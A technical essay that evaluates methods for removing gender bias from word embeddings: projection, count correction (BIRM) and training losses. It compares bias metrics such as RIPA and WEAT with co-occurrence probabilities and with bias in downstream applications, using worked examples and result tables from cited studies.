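In the current version of their earlier paper on analogies, Ethayarajh and colleagues explicitly assume proportionality. They suppose that the context vectors can be obtained by rotating or reflecting the word vectors and rescaling them, and they rule out any direction in which the sign flips. But a negative eigenvalue requires such a flip. In the 2019 paper, they expect λ to be close to 1 in practice and cite in support Mimno and Thompson, who found that SGNS context vectors point away from the word vectors.

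Projection can be harmful when word and context vectors differ by a sign flip. Suppose vectors have two entries, and each word's context vector is its word vector with the sign of the second entry flipped. Let v(he) − v(she) be (1, 0.5), so that u(he) − u(she) is (1, −0.5), and let v(t) be (0.5, 1). Then v(t) · (u(he) − u(she)) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so t already satisfies parity. Projection changes v(t) to (−0.3, 0.6), and the same product becomes −0.6, which makes t 0.55 times as probable near *he* as near *she*.

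Projecting along the differences between *context* vectors would fix this, because v₀(w) · ( u(x) − u(y) ) = 0 would then hold by construction, with no need for λ. But this requires the context vectors, which people usually discard.

The comparison with an unbiased corpus has another problem. Projection changes v(doctor) but not v(he) or u(doctor), so it changes the entry with *doctor* as the central word and *he* as the neighbour but not the entry with the roles reversed. If the window extends equally far to both sides, these two entries must be equal in any real corpus, so in general no such corpus could produce the new table. Projecting the context vectors in the same way would restore the symmetry if the premises held, but the probabilities implied by the new table still might not add up to 1.

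### Correcting the counts before training

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) still constrains vectors, but does so during GloVe training, with an extra term that keeps part of each neutral word's vector at right angles to a gender direction. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) instead changes the co-occurrence probabilities and then trains on the result. This method doesn't rely on inner products matching PMI.

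They are mainly concerned with indirect bias. If texts use both *engineer* and *handsome* mostly for men, the two words will co-occur more often than their meanings explain, even in sentences without a pronoun. In their example, *engineer* refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and texts are three times as likely to describe a male engineer as handsome as a female one. If texts mention 200 male and 100 female engineers, and call 3% of the men and 1% of the women handsome, there are 6 + 1 = 7 cases. With 150 men and 150 women, there would be 4.5 + 1.5 = 6. The corrected probability of *handsome* with *engineer* is therefore 6/7 of the original.

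In general, the method gives each occurrence of a word pair a score s, which is −1 in masculine surroundings, 1 in feminine surroundings and 0 otherwise. The probability of words a and b together is

P(a, b) = Σ P(a | b, s) P(s | b) P(b)

where the sum runs over the three values of s. To make b neutral, George and colleagues replace P(s | b) by P(s), the share of each score in the whole corpus. This is demographic parity with the surroundings in place of a pronoun.

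The 6/7 example goes further than this rule because it assumes equal numbers of men and women. If the whole corpus mentioned men twice as often as women, *engineer* would already satisfy the rule and the factor would be 1. George and colleagues say one can set the two shares equal, but they prefer the corpus shares because unequal numbers may not indicate bias when the attribute concerns a minority group.

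Most word pairs have no *he* or *she* nearby, so the method also uses evidence from other words. Each word w receives a score proportional to

log ( p(w | A) / p(w | B) )

where A is a list of masculine words and B a list of feminine ones. This is the difference in PMI from the bridge, calculated directly from counts. Words on the two lists get fixed scores of −100 and 100, and the sign of the sum over the neighbouring words determines s. (As printed, the formula gives a positive score to words that occur near masculine ones, while the masculine words themselves get −100, so one of the signs must be wrong.)

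The method may succeed where editing a few entries would fail, because it changes a neutral word's counts with many other words. When Karkada's group erased the months' co-occurrences with one another, the pattern still appeared in the vectors, recovered from the rest of the table. Erasing only the link between *engineer* and *he* could fail in the same way, since *engineer*'s counts with *handsome* and many other words would still reflect the association. George and colleagues report modest reductions in indirect stereotypes.

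The method needs the corpus, so it can't repair already published vectors. It also assumes that a neutral version of *engineer* would occur with *handsome* as often as the real word does in surroundings with the same score. GloVe fits the corrected table with some reconstruction error, so the vectors satisfy parity only approximately even if the corrected counts satisfy it exactly.

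## Do constraints on the vectors make the probabilities fair?

A constraint on inner products can make probabilities fair only if the inner products closely follow the probabilities for the words that need protection. In 2019, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by computing the gender association of 432 words twice, once from SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia and once from the counts.

### Gender in the text and gender in the vectors

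Their measure is the relational inner product association (RIPA), the component of a word's vector along a gender direction. For a single attribute pair x and y, such as *he* and *she*, it is

RIPA(w) = v(w) · ( v(x) − v(y) ) / ‖v(x) − v(y)‖

Suppose the vectors fit PMI perfectly and every context vector is λ times the word vector. The inner product is then the log ratio of p(w | x) to p(w | y), divided by λ, and the length in the denominator depends only on how often x and y occur and co-occur. RIPA becomes

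log ( p(w | x) / p(w | y) ) / √( λ ( α − PMI(x, y) − log p(x, y) ) )

where α is a constant of the model. Anyone with the corpus can compute this second expression from counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ to 1 and α to −1, the value that best matched the lengths of the difference vectors for their ten gender pairs, and averaged both versions of RIPA over those pairs.

If *he* makes up 2% of a text and *she* 1%, and the two co-occur at the chance rate, the denominator is 2.74. A word twice as probable near *he* as near *she* then has a RIPA of 0.25. In the table, positive values indicate a male association and negative values a female one. The group rows give average absolute values.

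| | From the counts | From the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words with a gender by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 randomly chosen common words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| *nurse* | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| *housekeeper* | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| *doctor* | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| *architect* | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| *ballpark* | 0.254 | 0.050 |

On the scale of the example, a typical stereotyped word is twice as probable near one gender in the text, but the vectors imply a factor of 3.4. For *nurse*, the factor is 1.7 in the text and about 18 in the vectors. These conversions are rough because each gender pair has its own denominator. The text factor for *nurse* also looks low compared with the ratio of 3.73 that Valentini and colleagues found in Wikipedia with pooled word lists, so part of the apparent amplification may come from how Ethayarajh's group computed the text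 factor.

*Doctor* and *architect* surprisingly lean female in the counts. This may be because English Wikipedia contains 11.8 million occurrences of *he* and only 3.5 million of *she*, according to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. *Doctor* could form three times as many pairs with *he* as with *she* and still be more likely to appear near any given occurrence of *she*.

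The assumed constants can't explain the result, because a wrong λ would scale all the corpus values by the same factor. Instead, the average in the vectors is 2.3 times the corpus average for words with a gender by definition, 1.8 times for stereotyped words and 0.95 times for random ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that SGNS amplifies gender where it is already present and leaves most other words as they were.

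That last part holds only on average. The average for the random words barely moved, but *ballpark* lost four fifths of its association and *hormonal* went from −0.326 to −0.551. The published change scores also compare absolute values, so *architect* counts as a word whose association grew by 0.099, when it moved by 0.225 and changed sign. Someone who used the vectors to decide which way to correct *architect* would push it in the wrong direction.

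### Why stereotyped words fare worst

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts. Two words can have similar vectors because they occur together, or because they occur with the same other words. In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) found that the shared contexts doing most to tie *housekeeper* to female words were *matron*, *midwife*, *nurse*, *maid* and *governess*. The top two for *physician* were *midwife* and *nurse*. Neither word is female by definition, but both strengthen the link between *physician* and female words.

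The choice of inner product probably adds to the effect. RIPA multiplies two word vectors, whereas the PMI account needs a context vector for the pronoun. The comparison therefore combines the reconstruction error of SGNS with the error from using the wrong product, and can't separate the two.

If the vectors doubled every log ratio, a rule that requires equality would be unaffected, because a log ratio of zero would stay zero. Shared contexts are a bigger problem, because a job could be exactly as probable near *he* as near *she* and still get a vector closer to *she* than to *he* if it occurs in the same kinds of sentences as *nurse*.

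Errors of this kind also add up. Suppose a program sums the gender components of ten words in a job advertisement, each with an error of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 0.63. If the words share a stereotype and all the errors have the same sign, the total is off by 2.

### What projection leaves behind

James and Alvarez-Melis scored their two training losses and ordinary projection on RIPA and on a neighbourhood measure from Gonen and Goldberg. For each target word, this measure finds the nearest neighbours among the 1,000 male- and female-leaning words that the second training loss compares, and computes the share that are male-leaning. The table shows how far this share is from 0.5, the value for a balanced word.

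| Method | RIPA | Distance from a balanced neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.895 | 0.323 |
| Projection | 0.096 | 0.328 |
| Parity loss | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| Neighbour loss | 1.705 | 0.083 |
| Both losses | 0.372 | 0.034 |

Projection removes 97% of RIPA but does not reduce the gender bias in words' neighbourhoods. This agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's earlier finding that, after projection, stereotyped words still cluster by gender and a classifier can still recover which gender a word leaned towards.

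Geometry explains why. If *nurse* and *receptionist* have the same gender component, their difference has none, so removing that component from both leaves the distance between them unchanged. A word on the male side does move closer to them. For two unrelated vectors of length 1 with gender components of −0.3 and 0.3, the squared distance falls from about 2 to about 1.64. The PMI account leads to the same conclusion, because parity between *he* and *she* constrains two of the perhaps 50,000 entries in a word's row of the PMI matrix, and most of the others still reflect that *nurse* and *receptionist* occur in similar texts.

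The combined method does well on both scores, but its losses optimise something close to each score. The column heading in the original table also suggests that James and Alvarez-Melis averaged the shares over all targets before comparing them with 0.5. If they did, a target surrounded by male words would cancel out one surrounded by female words, and the score could be 0.034 even if many neighbourhoods were unbalanced.

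The neighbour loss alone leaves 59% of the original RIPA, so a word can have balanced neighbours without being neutral between pronouns. The reverse is also true.

### Changing the counts instead

George and colleagues' method, BIRM, corrects the co-occurrence counts before training. They tested it with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) of Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. WEAT takes two groups of target words, such as science and art words, and two groups of attribute words, such as male and female words. It scores each target word by how much closer it is, by cosine, to one attribute group than to the other. It then divides the difference between the two target groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores over all targets. The result lies between −2 and 2, and 0 means no association.

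George's group trained GloVe ten times for each method. They also tried counterfactual data substitution, which swaps gendered words in the corpus. The table gives the median WEAT scores. The first three rows test direct bias, and the last three use stereotyped adjectives such as *handsome* and *sentimental* in place of gendered words.

| Association | GloVe | BIRM | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
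| Maths/art with male/female words | 0.901 | 0.200 | −0.734 |
| Science/art with male/female words | 0.891 | 0.239 | −0.623 |
| Career/home with male/female names | 1.765 | 1.705 | 1.595 |
| Professions with adjectives | 1.140 | 0.810 | 1.029 |
| Maths/art with adjectives | 1.306 | 1.137 | 1.382 |
| Science/art with adjectives | 1.289 | 1.152 | 1.346 |

BIRM removes most of the direct association for maths and science but barely changes the link between names and careers. The indirect associations shrink by 11 to 29%, though the training runs overlap heavily for maths and science. Substitution reverses two of the direct associations and leaves the indirect ones mostly in place. George and colleagues call their results "modest but suggestive".

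In their most informative test, they added 32,000 sentences that describe *he* or *she* with one of 20 made-up adjectives and one of 20 made-up nouns. Each made-up word occurs three times as often with the pronoun of its stereotype as with the other. An adjective and a noun with the same stereotype occur together 100 times, and a mixed pair 60 times. GloVe turns this moderate difference into a WEAT score of 1.998, almost the maximum. WEAT evidently measures how cleanly two groups separate and is a poor measure of the size of a probability ratio.

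BIRM lowers that score to 1.41. The sentences are built so that, once the pronoun is known, the adjective doesn't depend on the noun, so if BIRM always identified the gender correctly, the corrected counts would contain no association between adjectives and nouns. The remaining score must come from mistakes in identifying gender, from the GloVe fit, or from WEAT's tendency to magnify small differences.

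Ethayarajh and colleagues show that with one word in each group, the WEAT score is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. Changing the attribute words can reverse the sign. *Door* is rated more male than *curtain* if the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female if they are *man* and *woman*.

Scores for single words were very unstable in George's experiments. The RIPA of *science* in unmodified GloVe ranged from −0.774 to 0.762, and that of *executive* from −1.337 to 0.506. Part of this may be an artefact, because the main direction of a set of difference vectors has no natural sign, and the scores can change sign between runs unless one fixes it each time. This seems plausible because the medians are close to zero even for career and home words, which WEAT separates strongly.

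### Constraining the right words

A constraint also has to be applied to the right words. Bolukbasi's group used a classifier to extend a short list of legitimately gendered words, which projection should leave unchanged. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the extended list included *wolf_cub* and left out *godfather*. Among strongly gendered analogies, projection with this list preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. They then projected a word only if its component along a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as *doctor* and *midwife*, was larger than its component along the ordinary gender direction. This preserved 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

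Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, found a related problem in gender-neutral GloVe, which keeps gender in a reserved part of each vector. They compared each word's inner products with all the other words before and after the intervention. The words that changed most were pairs like *waiter* and *waitress*, whose gender component had grown. Stereotyped words changed much less. The method still did well on its usual test, in which a program must distinguish pairs like *waiter* and *waitress* from pairs like *doctor* and *nurse*, because strengthening the gender component of the first kind of pair is enough to pass.

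None of these scores measures p(t | he) and p(t | she). RIPA uses inner products of word vectors, WEAT uses cosines, and the neighbourhood measure uses distances. James and Alvarez-Melis trained on an estimate of the two probabilities but did not report how far apart the probabilities were before and after. Changing the vectors can change the probabilities a program computes from them, but not the text, so a test of parity should report those computed probabilities.

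### Measuring the probabilities by counting

Valentini and colleagues tested how well their count-based log ratios and cosine measures, both computed from the same Wikipedia corpus, correlated with the share of women in American occupations. The correlation was 0.69 for the log ratios and 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe. The log ratios' correlation rose to 0.79 when they gave less weight to occupations with small counts, which is possible because every count has a standard error. For the gender of ambiguous first names, the correlations were 0.78 for the log ratios and 0.75 for both kinds of vectors.

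Vectors rank occupations about as well as counts do. But two measures can each correlate at 0.7 with the share of women in a job and still disagree about many individual words. That share is also not the right answer for a text, because the text may describe the job differently.

When measured with counts, most of the occupations had a bias that differed significantly from zero. For the SGNS scores, a permutation test that shuffles words between the male and female lists detected a significant bias in only two. Each list has eight words, which is too few for a powerful test. The difference matters for a fairness rule because a vector does not show how much text it was estimated from.

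Rekabsaz and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They multiplied word vectors by *context* vectors, passed the products through the logistic function and normalised the results, which gives smoothed estimates of co-occurrence. Correlations with the share of women in 96 occupations from census data were:

| Method | Cosine of word vectors | Co-occurrence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 0.65 | 0.70 |
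| GloVe | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Positive PMI, from counts | 0.52 | 0.64 |

They describe the advantage of co-occurrence as consistent, but GloVe's cosines did better on a second set of 40 occupations (0.61 against 0.57). For SGNS, the result supports using a context vector for the pronoun, as the PMI account requires. The smoothing also seems to help, since the SGNS estimates beat the raw counts. This fits the idea that vectors fill in missing evidence from related words.

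In the same paper, Rekabsaz and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, whether fair text produces fair vectors. They added a copy of every sentence with its gendered words swapped, such as *he* for *she*. Every neutral word then satisfies parity, except where the swaps are imperfect. All ten occupations they plotted moved into the range they treat as unbiased. This method changes the gendered words' co-occurrence counts with the entire vocabulary. The vectors for the months still formed a circle after the months' co-occurrences with each other were removed, which suggests that editing the count for a single pair of words is much less promising.

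In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) compare the PMI gap, ln p(y | x₁) − ln p(y | x₂), with the plain difference in probabilities that demographic parity uses. Both are zero when the two probabilities are equal, but the PMI gap's sensitivity to a pair's probability is one divided by that probability, so it is greatest for rare pairs. Ten more pairs of *doctor* and *he* in the invented corpus would raise the plain difference from 0.001 to 0.0015 and the PMI gap from 0.69 to 0.92. A tolerance set on the PMI gap is therefore strictest for rare pairs, whose counts are the least reliable.

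Word frequency also causes errors. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* reports that, in a shuffled Wikipedia, cosines gave common words a male association, which was large for words with about 10,000 or more occurrences, and GloVe gave rare words a female association. A constraint on cosines would therefore change thousands of words that need no correction. Inner products avoid the part of this error that comes from the lengths of the pronoun vectors, but the experiment did not test inner products.

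### Do the scores predict what applications do?

Most people who constrain word vectors care about the programs that use them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) deliberately made vectors more and less biased. They used the vectors to build applications for hate speech detection and coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared the vectors' WEAT scores with the applications' errors. Over hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, the correlation was fairly high in a handful of conditions, but absent or negative in most.

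Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier study found little correlation because of its word lists. That study had measured associations with maths and art, while the coreference test is about jobs. One test sentence reads "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A biased program does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. Katô and Miyao measured WEAT with the jobs and pronouns from the test itself, over 45 sets of vectors for each method. The rank correlation between WEAT and the program's bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the old lists.

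This is the best evidence that constraining vectors can do some good. But the vectors ranged from debiased to deliberately over-biased, and a measure can track differences that large without being accurate near zero. When WEAT was zero, the program still scored about 0.1 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on stereotyped sentences. For hate speech, even matched word lists gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) report a similar dependence on the data for language models. A strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they measured the model's internal bias on a different dataset from the one used for the application.

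A constraint can also backfire. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) used about 400,000 biographies to train a program to guess which of 28 occupations a person had. To measure fairness, they calculated the gap between the shares of women and men the program classified correctly in each occupation, then averaged the gaps. They also tested how well a second program could recover the person's gender from the first program's internal representation.

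| GloVe vectors | Occupation correct | Gap between women and men | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Projection of neutral words only | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Projection of all words, gendered pairs merged | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |
| Unchanged, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |

Projecting the gender component out of only the neutral words, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed, widened the gap. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components had acted as noise that obscured the signal from *he* and *she*. Removing this noise made it easier for the program to detect the person's gender.

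Merging the pairs gives *he* and *she* the same vector, so any probability computed from the vectors is the same for both. This is the strictest possible constraint on the pair, yet the gap shrank by only a quarter. Projecting all words without merging the pairs raised the gap to 10.3 points. These results show that parity in the vectors can coexist with more unequal treatment of people. They don't test the PMI approximation, because the gap measures a different kind of fairness from demographic parity.

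### A rough rule or a guarantee?

One could defend vector constraints as a rough rule for frequent words. SGNS vectors reproduce the average gender association of random common words, rank occupations about as well as counts do, and predict the bias of a coreference program when the word lists match. These findings are useful to someone who has access only to published vectors and wants to reduce the average bias of a long list of jobs.

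The constraint doesn't guarantee fair probabilities for a particular word. In the published examples, the gender association of *architect* has opposite signs in the text and in the vectors. The errors are also largest on average for words with a strong gender association, which include the stereotyped words that people most want to constrain. On this evidence, I would accept the constraint only as a rough rule for groups of words.

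The evidence against using single words comes mostly from products of two word vectors, from cosines, and from training with default settings, so a better-designed constraint might do better. An experiment could settle this by splitting a corpus the size of English Wikipedia by article and training SGNS on one half, with noise words drawn in proportion to their raw frequencies. It would keep both the word and context vectors and, for each target t, compare u(t) · ( v(he) − v(she) ) with the log of p(t | he) / p(t | she), counted in the other half.

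To estimate a ratio near 1 to within 10% with 95% confidence, the second half of the corpus must contain about 550 pairs of the word with *she* and 1,850 with *he*, if pairs are independent. With a window of ten words on each side, a word needs roughly 30,000 occurrences in the whole corpus, and about 5,000 words in Wikipedia have that many. The results should include the typical error, the share of words with the wrong sign, and separate figures for stereotyped jobs over several training runs. Comparing the log ratios from the two halves would show how well plain counts from the first predict the second.

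Invented words, like those of George and colleagues, could isolate the effect of shared contexts. Researchers could add to the text an invented job title that is exactly as probable near *he* as near *she* but otherwise occurs in the same sentences as *nurse* and *midwife*. If its inner products with *he* and *she* were equal, shared contexts would be less of a problem than the 2019 results suggest. If they differed, forcing them to be equal would introduce a bias that the text doesn't have.

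The last step would test the constraint. One would train a program to predict words from the vectors, keeping the vectors fixed, and compare p(t | he) with p(t | she) with and without the constraint. If the two probabilities were within, say, 20% of each other for nearly all frequent words, including the stereotyped jobs and the planted words, the constraint would be good enough for practical use. If the planted words were still more probable with one pronoun than the other, one would have to measure the probabilities directly instead of relying on equal inner products.
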